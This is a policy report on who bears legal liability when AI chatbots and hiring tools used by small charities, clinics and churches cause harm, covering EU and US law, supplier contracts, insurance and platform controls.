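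Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not give rise to a product liability claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that sells a money-handling AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries but not for the money the agent loses. For many small deployers, the excluded harms are more likely than the covered ones. A housing charity's software may unfairly reject a job applicant, a benefits chatbot may give a claimant the wrong deadline, and a church's chatbot may reveal what a member told it in confidence. All three people would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination or data protection law.

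### Which member states have applied it

At least four of the 27 member states have passed the necessary laws. Reed Smith counted three in late summer, and Germany followed in October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but it would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline (Riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*).

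| Member states | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Passed on 16 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Passed on 25 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Passed on 7 July 2026 |
| Germany | Passed on 8 October 2026 and published on 27 October |
| Sweden | Committee approval in November 2026, with a vote planned for 25 November |
| Netherlands, Slovakia | Bills in parliament in late summer 2026 |
| Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia | Drafts in late summer 2026 |
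| Austria | Ministry draft, with no government bill by 4 December 2026 |
| Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | First steps in late summer 2026, without a published draft |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress in late summer 2026 |

Some of the states in the lower rows may have acted since. Patients in states that miss the deadline will be worse off for a while, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. A Spanish patient would have to sue under existing Spanish law, which the court would have to interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed. She might also be able to claim compensation from the Spanish state for missing the deadline, but neither protection is much of a substitute for a right to see the supplier's evidence.

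### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed new liability rules for products and for AI (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA*). The AI proposal, known as the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims that depend on somebody's fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a party's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output.

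The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October 2025. The EU therefore has no general liability law specific to AI, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

The proposal would have benefited small deployers by helping some people with claims that the product directive excludes, such as rejected job applicants, to get evidence from a supplier. But its easier rules of proof would also have applied to claims against deployers, for instance those that had ignored the instructions for a high-risk system. A charity might then have faced more claims that it found hard to answer, though only where it had failed in a duty.

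In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the issue divided the parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody would call an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people would hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

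Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, some of which are not yet in force. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had also insisted that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk, of the AI governance non-profit Future of Life Institute, named Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss is also from the centre-right, so the division is not strictly between parties.

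Kokalari's argument is reasonable on prevention, since it is hard to know what another law would add while some of the AI Act's rules, including those for high-risk uses, have yet to apply. It doesn't address compensation, because fines under the Act do not go to the person harmed. Van Sparrentak's comparison also overlooks the new product directive, which already treats an AI company much like the maker of a phone charger when its product injures somebody. The real gaps are the harms the directive excludes and damage done during testing, before any product is on the market. Recent incidents involving AI agents, some during testing, have intensified calls for new rules, but a law written in response might do little for a job applicant rejected by a charity's software.

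### AI as a product in US courts

American courts have not agreed on whether AI is a product, and they were long reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

The best-known decision about a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

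In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her decision but don't have to.

Under her distinction, a patient in the warfarin example would have a difficult case. The patient would have a stronger complaint about the supplier releasing an update without testing how it handled medicines than about the sentence the chatbot wrote. The patient would also have trouble making the clinic pay under product liability, because American courts have usually regarded hospitals as providing a service rather than selling the devices they use.

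### Component suppliers and trained intermediaries

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many state courts follow, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. A company that sells ordinary valves, for example, does not have to find out what every customer will build with them.

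Google was a defendant in *Garcia* because, according to the complaint, it had helped to develop the model behind the app. Judge Conway allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app. A developer that only sells the public access to a general-purpose model would have a much stronger defence.

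The rule assumes that whoever assembles the product knows more about it than the component's supplier does. That is usually true of an engineering company that buys valves, but it is not true of a free clinic whose receptionist creates a chatbot by typing a few instructions into a general-purpose service. The clinic would be the assembler, and the developer could argue that nothing was wrong with its model. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the component rules to suggest factors that courts should consider when AI causes harm, including the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, whether the supplier should have foreseen the use, and how far each party contributed to the outcome. If courts gave real weight to expertise, the developer would find it harder to shift liability for a foreseeable failure to the clinic.

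Suppliers may also say that they warned the clinic. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug can usually fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who understands the warning, knows the patient and decides whether the drug is worth the risk. A related rule covers other products sold to knowledgeable buyers. In 2016 California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave such a buyer to pass on a warning only if it actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to do so.

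None of the reasons for trusting a doctor applies to a deployer without technical staff. A clinic manager who reads that a chatbot "may produce inaccurate output" does not learn which answers to distrust. Nobody at the clinic considers whether the chatbot is suitable for each patient or sees its answers before the patient does. Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings found that even people who can check an AI system's answers gain little from a general warning.

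The doctrine already has an exception that fits these facts. The Restatement requires a drug's maker to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave a baby a polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. The court held that the manufacturer should have ensured that the parents were warned, because it could foresee that no doctor would weigh the risks for each child. A company that sells a patient chatbot to small clinics can also foresee that no doctor will weigh the risks for each patient. Whether or not the exception applies, the patient can still argue that the design was defective, because an adequate warning is generally a defence only to a claim about warnings.

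In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle some of these questions nationwide. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court on grounds that include defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. This resembles the EU's approach and would suit small deployers, as long as courts did not treat a few typed instructions as a substantial modification.

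The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it in the next four weeks, it will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate that day, so Hawley or somebody else would have to reintroduce it. Until such a bill becomes law, a patient's chances in court will depend on which state she lives in and whether its judges find *Garcia* convincing.

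## When the deployer is sued: negligence, contracts and insurance

People harmed by an AI system will often sue the charity or clinic that offered it, because that is the organisation they dealt with. Many will have no product liability claim and will have to rely on negligence or discrimination law. A deployer that loses can try to recover the money from its supplier or its insurer, but suppliers' standard terms usually let it recover very little, and some liability policies now exclude AI.

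### Carelessness and lack of skill

A person suing for negligence usually has to prove that the deployer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused the harm. Inexperience is no excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, even though the man she injured was teaching her to drive. American law is similar. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, doing something can itself be negligent if the person doing it lacks the competence that a reasonable person would have realised it needed. A charity that tells a court nobody on its staff understands software may therefore strengthen the case against it.

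Courts don't hold everyone to an expert's standard, though. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a new handle to his back door, and it came off in the hand of a visitor, who fell and was hurt. The Court of Appeal asked whether the householder had worked as well as a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, decided that he had, and rejected the claim.

A parish can reasonably install a chatbot that gives the times of Mass after trying a few dozen questions, much as a householder can fit a door handle. A chatbot for people at risk of an eating disorder is more like rewiring the house, which a sensible householder leaves to an electrician. Before offering one, a charity without technical staff would probably need to see the supplier's test results for that kind of use or have somebody qualified look at it.

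Complaints also change what is reasonable for a deployer to do. Until October 2022, NEDA could have said that it relied on a published trial of Tessa and had no reason to doubt the product. Once NEDA had seen another charity's screenshots of Tessa's advice about snacks, a court might have expected its staff to ask the chatbot questions about dieting, which they were able to do. But a deployer that takes such steps is not negligent just because an overnight update makes the system dangerous. A client who is harmed must then claim against the supplier or bear the loss.

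### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

The best-known decision against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the airline and responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this argument. It held that the airline had a duty to its customers to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, as The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who’s Actually Liable?* (2026) explains. The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another, and awarded him about C$812, including interest and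 fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it offers little guidance on how careful a small deployer has to be, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt was also a paying customer who lost money. American courts are often reluctant to compensate people for purely financial loss caused by careless information, particularly when the person or organisation that gave it had no financial interest in the matter. A client who misses a benefits deadline because of a charity's free chatbot could therefore have a weaker claim than Moffatt.

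A German case from May 2026 is closer to a small clinic's situation. The chatbot on a cosmetic medicine company's website told users that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic surgery, a title neither had earned. A consumer association sued. The company replied that a contractor had built and configured the chatbot, using only accurate text from the website. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still held the company responsible and ordered it to stop making the claims. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the case with *Moffatt* because both defendants tried to treat the chatbot as a third party.

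The Hamm court relied heavily on the company's control over the chatbot. After the complaint, the company quickly had an extra instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist" added. The court concluded that the company could have done this before launch, and should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications. A charity that cannot get its supplier to change anything has a better excuse for the first wrong answer, but much less for leaving the chatbot switched on afterwards. The decision was not final as of June, and the company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

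Suppliers and deployers tend to say that users should check what an AI system tells them. Google tried this defence in LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps, although none of the linked pages did so. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered the truth. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

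The court called the summaries Google's own statements, partly because only Google could influence the algorithms. Google was both the developer and the deployer, so the court did not have to decide whether a chatbot's answers on a charity's website are the statements of the charity or of the company that supplies the chatbot. Its reasoning about algorithms suggests they are the supplier's, whereas the Hamm court's reasoning about instructions and filters suggests they are the deployer's. A court could also hold both responsible. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal.

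Neither German court awarded damages for the false statements. Both issued orders to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots, but the cases do not establish this for compensation. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for its AI system's statements. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, is more cautious and notes that two recent decisions took different approaches.

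There is a good argument for holding deployers responsible. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, compares AI systems to human agents and warns that organisations would otherwise have a reason to replace staff with AI just to escape liability. If a NEDA helpline volunteer had recommended a calorie deficit, NEDA could hardly have denied responsibility. The comparison is weaker when it comes to correcting mistakes, because a charity can train a volunteer and listen to a few calls, while a small deployer can often do nothing except stop using the chatbot. Holding the deployer liable to the client is therefore much more reasonable if the deployer can recover the money from a supplier who caused the mistake.

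California adopted part of this approach in a 2025 law, AB 316. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that defendants can still bring evidence about foreseeability and comparative fault, so a charity in California can argue that its supplier was mostly at fault.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided

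Job applicants may be able to sue the supplier directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday and got none. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a supplier can be such an agent if employers hand over one of their traditional tasks to it, such as rejecting applicants. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against the supplier, Workday, but allowed the claims that its tools had a disproportionate effect on protected groups.

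Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical that closely fits small deployers. A supplier secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers use it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable for it in this example without agency liability.

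This doesn't make every AI company an agent. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, distinguishes suppliers whose systems influence the decision from those that only provide a tool, such as a database without scores. By that test, the supplier of a recruitment product that ranks applicants counts as an agent. The outcome is less clear if a charity manager pastes CVs into a general AI assistant, because the assistant's supplier could say it never agreed to do any hiring.

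Another gap affects the smallest employers. The federal ban on race discrimination applies to employers with at least 15 staff, and the ban on age discrimination to those with at least 20. Both bans also cover a supplier acting as the agent of such an employer. Rejected applicants to a charity with 12 staff probably cannot use either ban against the charity or its supplier, and have to rely on state law. Some states protect applicants to much smaller organisations. The US Constitution also bars most discrimination claims by ministers against their churches.

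California law offers another way to sue suppliers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were. Under California law, a supplier is responsible for its own part in the hiring process. Lin let the claims proceed even though the plaintiffs live outside California, because they alleged that Workday had designed and run the tools from its headquarters there.

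Discrimination will still be hard to prove. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not have Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday could keep this protection even if it told the public that it tests for bias. Unfortunately for small deployers, the ruling also gives suppliers that want to protect their test results a reason not to share them with customers, because a company that shows confidential legal advice to outsiders usually loses the right to keep it secret.

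No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let older applicants bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to split the claims up, describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It pointed out that customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No appeals court has considered the agency theory, and in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on an age-discrimination question (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

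Even if Mobley wins, employers will remain liable for their own decisions. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects applicants to keep suing employers. Mills reports that since October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. An employer that loses under the main federal discrimination law has no right under that law to make others contribute to what it owes, because the Supreme Court ruled out such claims in 1981. To recover anything from the supplier, it must rely on state law or its contract.

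### Clinicians, volunteers and charities

A clinician who uses AI must still provide the care that a reasonably competent clinician would. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI. A doctor who sends a patient a faulty AI draft has adopted it as her own advice. Doctors often did this in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, so sending faulty drafts is likely to be a common way for clinicians to become liable.

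The clinic is usually liable for its employees' mistakes as well. It may also have been careless itself, for example if it let a chatbot answer questions about medicines without asking any clinician whether that was safe. A claim based on the clinic's own carelessness doesn't depend on finding an individual who read the chatbot's answer and missed the error.

The US federal government can treat a community health centre that it funds as part of the Public Health Service, so that patients with malpractice claims sue the United States instead of the centre. Volunteers and staff at free clinics can get the same protection if the clinic applies for it, but the clinic itself cannot. The protection covers medical and related work, but it may not extend to a chatbot that gives advice without a clinician, because no covered person would have treated the patient.

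The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects unpaid volunteers at charities from most negligence claims, but it does not protect the charities themselves. A volunteer who approves a bad AI draft will rarely have to pay for the harm. The Act does not cover gross negligence, reckless misconduct or breaches of civil rights law, so it may not help a volunteer who uses AI to reject tenants or job applicants.

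American charities were once largely immune from negligence claims. Most states have abolished that rule, but a few have kept part of it. New Jersey generally bars negligence claims by the people a charity serves. Massachusetts caps most claims arising from charitable work at $20,000, with a higher cap for medical malpractice. Texas caps damages at $500,000 per person if the charity carries enough insurance.

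These rules keep charities open by limiting what the people they harm can recover. A Massachusetts client who lost $80,000 could recover only $20,000 from the charity, however careless it was. The limits do not protect commercial suppliers, so the client has a strong reason to sue the supplier too. The limits also weaken the charity's incentive to be careful, much as having too little money to pay a claim would.

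### What suppliers promise their customers

The commercial terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 are typical of large suppliers. The companies did not promise that their systems' answers would be accurate, and they made the customer responsible for deciding whether an answer was suitable for its purpose and whether a person should check it. Anthropic also required customers to tell their users to check factual statements before relying on them, which is similar to the defence that failed in Munich.

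Both companies generally limited what they would owe a customer to the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months. Microsoft's standard customer agreement had a similar limit for subscriptions and a $5,000 limit for free products. Charities often get software free, so a limit based only on fees could leave them unable to recover anything.

A manager who uses a personal account may be even worse off. The AI Downside reports that Anthropic's consumer terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 or six months' fees. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit is $120.

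Suppliers offer some indemnities, but mainly for copyright and other intellectual property claims. If a charity's AI-written leaflet copies somebody's poem, the supplier may defend the charity and pay the damages, but the indemnity doesn't apply if the leaflet gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Copyright indemnities can also have conditions. When Microsoft extended its indemnity in 2023 to customers building their own products on its Azure OpenAI service, it required them to test those products and keep the results. A small deployer that could not do the testing might lose the indemnity.

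Contracts can also require the customer to indemnify the AI supplier. OpenAI's business terms required customers to cover its losses from claims about applications they had built on its models. Suppose a charity builds a chatbot this way and an injured client sues OpenAI instead of the charity. The limit in the charity's contract does not bind the client, but OpenAI could ask the charity to repay whatever it had to pay the client, which might leave the charity with the whole bill. Colorado's ban on certain indemnities would prevent this only in some discrimination cases.

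The contract analysis company TermScout reported in 2025 that such one-sided terms are common. It found that 88 per cent of AI suppliers limited their own liability, but only 38 per cent limited the customer's, and 17 per cent promised to comply with all applicable laws. These were published terms, and large customers often negotiate better ones.

A small charity has almost no chance of negotiating its supplier's terms. It usually accepts them by ticking a box, and an hour of a lawyer's time may cost more than its yearly subscription. Fellows's advice to review indemnities and audit rights is sensible for a company with a legal department. A charity paying $600 a year can ask for the same things, but the supplier loses very little by refusing.

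Suppliers have a reasonable case for some limit on their liability. A company that earns $600 from a customer cannot accept unlimited liability for whatever that customer does with a general assistant unless it charges much more. But that is a poor argument for applying the same limit to a product sold for a known purpose. A company that sells a benefits chatbot to 2,000 charities can estimate the likely harm and insure against it far more easily than each charity can.

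### Unfair terms and organisations

Consumer law often strikes out terms like these, but it does little for organisations. The EU directive on unfair contract terms protects only natural persons, so a charity cannot rely on it even if its manager knows no more about software than the average consumer.

National law sometimes goes further. German courts review standard terms between businesses too and will usually strike out a liability limit that covers gross negligence or defeats the main purpose of the contract. The German clinic in the warfarin example might therefore recover much more than the €1,200 its contract allowed.

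In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects organisations that deal on a supplier's standard terms. A supplier cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other limits on its liability must be reasonable. If the supplier caps its liability at a fixed sum, a court considers whether it could have afforded to pay more or bought insurance. Both factors favour a small charity in a dispute with a large AI company. But much of this protection does not apply if UK law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, or if the contract counts as an international supply contract.

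American courts can refuse to enforce terms that are "unconscionable", meaning grossly unfair both in how they were agreed and in their content. Organisations seldom win on this ground, and courts normally assume that an organisation could have read the terms and chosen another supplier. That assumption is weak when most other suppliers set the same limit on liability.

### AI exclusions in insurance policies

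A charity that can't recover from its supplier will turn to its insurer. General liability insurance covers injuries, damaged property and some other wrongs, such as defamation. For claims over bad advice that only costs a client money, the charity usually needs professional liability insurance. For claims of discrimination against job applicants, it needs employment practices insurance, which many small charities don't have. So a charity may have no cover for an AI error even if none of its policies mention AI.

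Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. One removes general liability cover for any injury, damage or other listed harm arising out of generative AI. A narrower version leaves injuries and property damage covered but excludes harms such as defamation and some advertising-related copyright claims.

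Even the narrower exclusion could affect many churches, because writing newsletters and emails is one of their most common uses of AI. For example, it would exclude a claim by a former treasurer who was defamed in an AI-written newsletter.

The exclusions apply to AI that creates content, so they may not affect software that only ranks people. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for some management and professional liability policies. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said in late 2025 that it had no plans to use its own. The existence of standard wording therefore does not show how many charities have lost cover, and a treasurer has to check the policy for an exclusion at each renewal.

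In an invented example, a US food charity pays $600 a year for a chatbot. The chatbot wrongly tells a client with a peanut allergy that a sauce is safe, and her losses come to $80,000. A court finds the charity negligent because its staff had ignored an earlier complaint. The charity has $40,000 in reserves and spends $30,000 on its defence. Its contract with the chatbot's supplier lets it recover at most $600 from the supplier, and the client does not sue the supplier.

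| The charity's position | Insurer pays | Charity pays | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured with no AI exclusion and a $1,000 deductible | $109,000 | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| Insured in the same way, in a state that limits damages to $20,000 | $49,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Uninsured, or insured with an AI exclusion | Nothing | Its whole $40,000 | At most $10,600 |

In the last row, the charity spends $30,000 on lawyers and has $10,000 left for the client, plus whatever it gets from the supplier. It then closes, and its other clients lose their food parcels. In the first row, the insurer can try to recover its money from the supplier, but because it takes over the charity's contractual rights, it will normally face the same $600 limit. The supplier loses very little in every row unless the client sues it directly.

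### Cover for churches and clinics, and insurers' safety requirements

Many insurance policies for churches and clinics were written to cover harm done by people. A church's pastoral counselling cover typically insures clergy and other people acting for the church. If a pastor's AI double tells a member to stay with a violent husband, the insurer could argue that no insured person gave counselling. The church would reply that the pastor chose to offer the advice through software. Malpractice policies raise a similar question because they usually cover professional services by insured clinicians. They should cover a doctor who sends a faulty AI draft, but cover is less certain when a chatbot answers patients by itself.

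If an insurance policy doesn't mention AI, the deployer and insurer are left to argue about whether it covers the system after somebody has been hurt. The deployer should describe what the system does and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers it. "We use a chatbot" is too vague, because the insurer may assume the chatbot only answers simple questions, such as when the organisation is open.

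The description also has to be accurate. An insurer may be able to cancel a policy or refuse a claim if the customer gave a materially wrong answer on the application form. Barna's survey suggests that many church leaders do not realise their church uses AI, so some churches could lose their cover through an honest mistake.

Cyber insurance is a precedent for using insurance to make customers safer. Many insurers now ask customers to protect accounts with a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. A small office can do this, and an insurer can check it easily. But researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than its supporters had hoped.

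Insurers' application forms could ask organisations that use AI whether clients can reach a person, who reads complaints, and whether staff can switch the system off and have tried it. A manager without technical training can answer these questions, and most of the answers are easy to check. They would be more useful than asking whether the organisation has an AI policy, because many charities have a policy document that nobody follows.

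Insurers can require real testing only from someone able to do it, usually the supplier, and a few already do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines a safety standard for AI agents with outside tests and insurance for the companies that pass. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and examines how well each system works before covering it. Such cover is mostly aimed at companies that build AI systems or use them on a large scale. It could still help a small charity that chose a tested and insured product, if the supplier's policy paid for injuries to the charity's clients as well as the supplier's own losses.

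## What platforms and shared services can do for small deployers

A charity without technical staff needs somebody to test its chatbot, notice changes and fix faults, even if it has insurance to pay for harm. The platform that hosts the chatbot can do much of this for thousands of customers at once. Religious denominations, umbrella charities and hospital networks can add knowledge of the people their members serve, which a platform usually lacks.

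### Where small deployers get their AI

Someone who can't program can build a chatbot in an afternoon. In 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up by typing instructions and uploading reference files. A food bank could upload its opening hours and eligibility rules, then send clients a link. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the company is retiring custom GPTs and moving their builders to "plugins", which also combine instructions and files.

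Microsoft's Copilot Studio also builds chatbots from plain-language instructions and can put them on an organisation's website. Microsoft's *Application Card* describes the product's intended customers as enterprises, software developers and IT teams. A parish secretary could use it, but would not have an IT team.

Other small deployers use AI that someone else has set up. Their staff may open a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT, or pick a ready-made chatbot from a marketplace such as OpenAI's GPT Store. Suppliers that serve a particular sector add AI to the software that churches use to keep membership records, charities use to manage donations and clinics use to book appointments. These suppliers know roughly what their customers will do with the AI, whereas a marketplace lists chatbots that strangers have built for almost any purpose.

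### Controls that only a platform has

A platform can spot faults that no single charity would notice, as a supplier can by pooling caseworkers' corrections. The platform also controls the default settings, updates and logs.

| Control | What the platform can do for every deployer | What a small deployer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | Turn on filters and an AI notice in every chatbot | Leave them on |
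| Blocked uses | Detect and stop uses it has not tested or does not allow | Read the rules and follow them |
| Version notices | Announce a change and let deployers try it first | Repeat a few test questions, once it knows of the change |
| Logs | Search all conversations for signs of failure | Read some transcripts, if the platform releases them |
| Incident reports | Match complaints from different deployers and warn the others | Report the complaints it receives |
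| Withdrawal | Switch off a faulty version everywhere, or restore the old one | Switch off its own chatbot |

The platform still depends on deployers for some information. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argues that organisations using AI need a way to report problems to whichever supplier can best fix them. A charity may be the first to hear that a chatbot has upset a client, but its report is little use if it goes to a general customer-service address.

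### What OpenAI and Microsoft provide

A platform can test chatbots cheaply. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 custom GPTs from OpenAI's store. Their software generated questions that invited each chatbot to break OpenAI's rules, and an AI model judged the answers. The model's judgements closely matched those of human raters. Model fees for the whole test came to $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot.

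At least one answer broke the rules in 58.7 per cent of the chatbots. The rate for the whole store is probably different, because the researchers searched only for chatbots about romance, cybersecurity and academic work. Not every violation hurts someone, since writing a student's essay counted as one.

The source of the violations matters more for small deployers. The researchers asked GPT-4, one of the underlying models, the same questions they had put to 688 of the chatbots. Of these chatbots, 382 had broken a rule, and GPT-4 also broke one in 348 of those cases (91 per cent). A volunteer who had built one of those chatbots would have had little chance of fixing it, but OpenAI could correct the model for everyone.

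When Rodriguez and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI asked them to fill in a public form for each chatbot, which the researchers considered unworkable for so many chatbots. Two weeks later, seven of the reported chatbots had disappeared from the store. So cheap tests protect people only if the platform runs them and acts on the results. The researchers acknowledge that the method also needs specialists before anyone can trust it on medical or legal advice. For a chatbot like Tessa, someone who understands eating disorders would have to decide which answers count as dangerous.

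OpenAI gives programmers much more notice of changes than it gives volunteers who use ChatGPT. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most of the models it supplies through its API, the service that connects them to other software. But on 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, though business customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April. When OpenAI removes a model, it automatically moves custom GPTs to a similar one. A volunteer may therefore have only two weeks to test the replacement, and may not know how.

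The builder of a custom GPT cannot read users' conversations with it. This protects clients' privacy, but it would prevent a food bank from reviewing transcripts as Tessa's researchers did. Builders using Copilot Studio can see which messages its default protection has blocked, according to itelio's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*. Microsoft has also released a preview of a tool that runs sets of test questions before and after a chatbot goes live. OpenAI scheduled its testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo. A charity using either company's tools would still have to work out which questions to ask.

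Defaults help small deployers most, because many will never open the settings. Microsoft turns on a filter for harmful content in Copilot Chat by default, and users can turn it off only if an administrator allows them to. In a charity with no IT staff, though, the administrator may be whoever signed up first. Builders in Copilot Studio can also lower the moderation level, according to a notice reposted by itelio, an IT company.

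OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions, such as those about housing, jobs or medical care, without human review. A charity manager who uploads 80 CVs has probably never read this rule, and the platform could help her far more by showing a warning when she uploads them. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's terms also leave customers to start any moderation of custom GPTs that stay inside one organisation. This suits a company with a compliance team much better than it suits a parish.

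### Controllers, processors and the Facebook fan page

Data protection law has long dealt with small organisations that use services they can't control. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A clinic that uses an online booking service is normally the controller, and the booking company is its processor.

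In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company with a Facebook "fan page". Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them, under terms the company could not negotiate. The data protection regulator in Schleswig-Holstein found that nobody had told visitors about the cookies, and ordered the company to close the page. The company argued that it had no influence over what Facebook did, so the regulator should have acted against Facebook instead.

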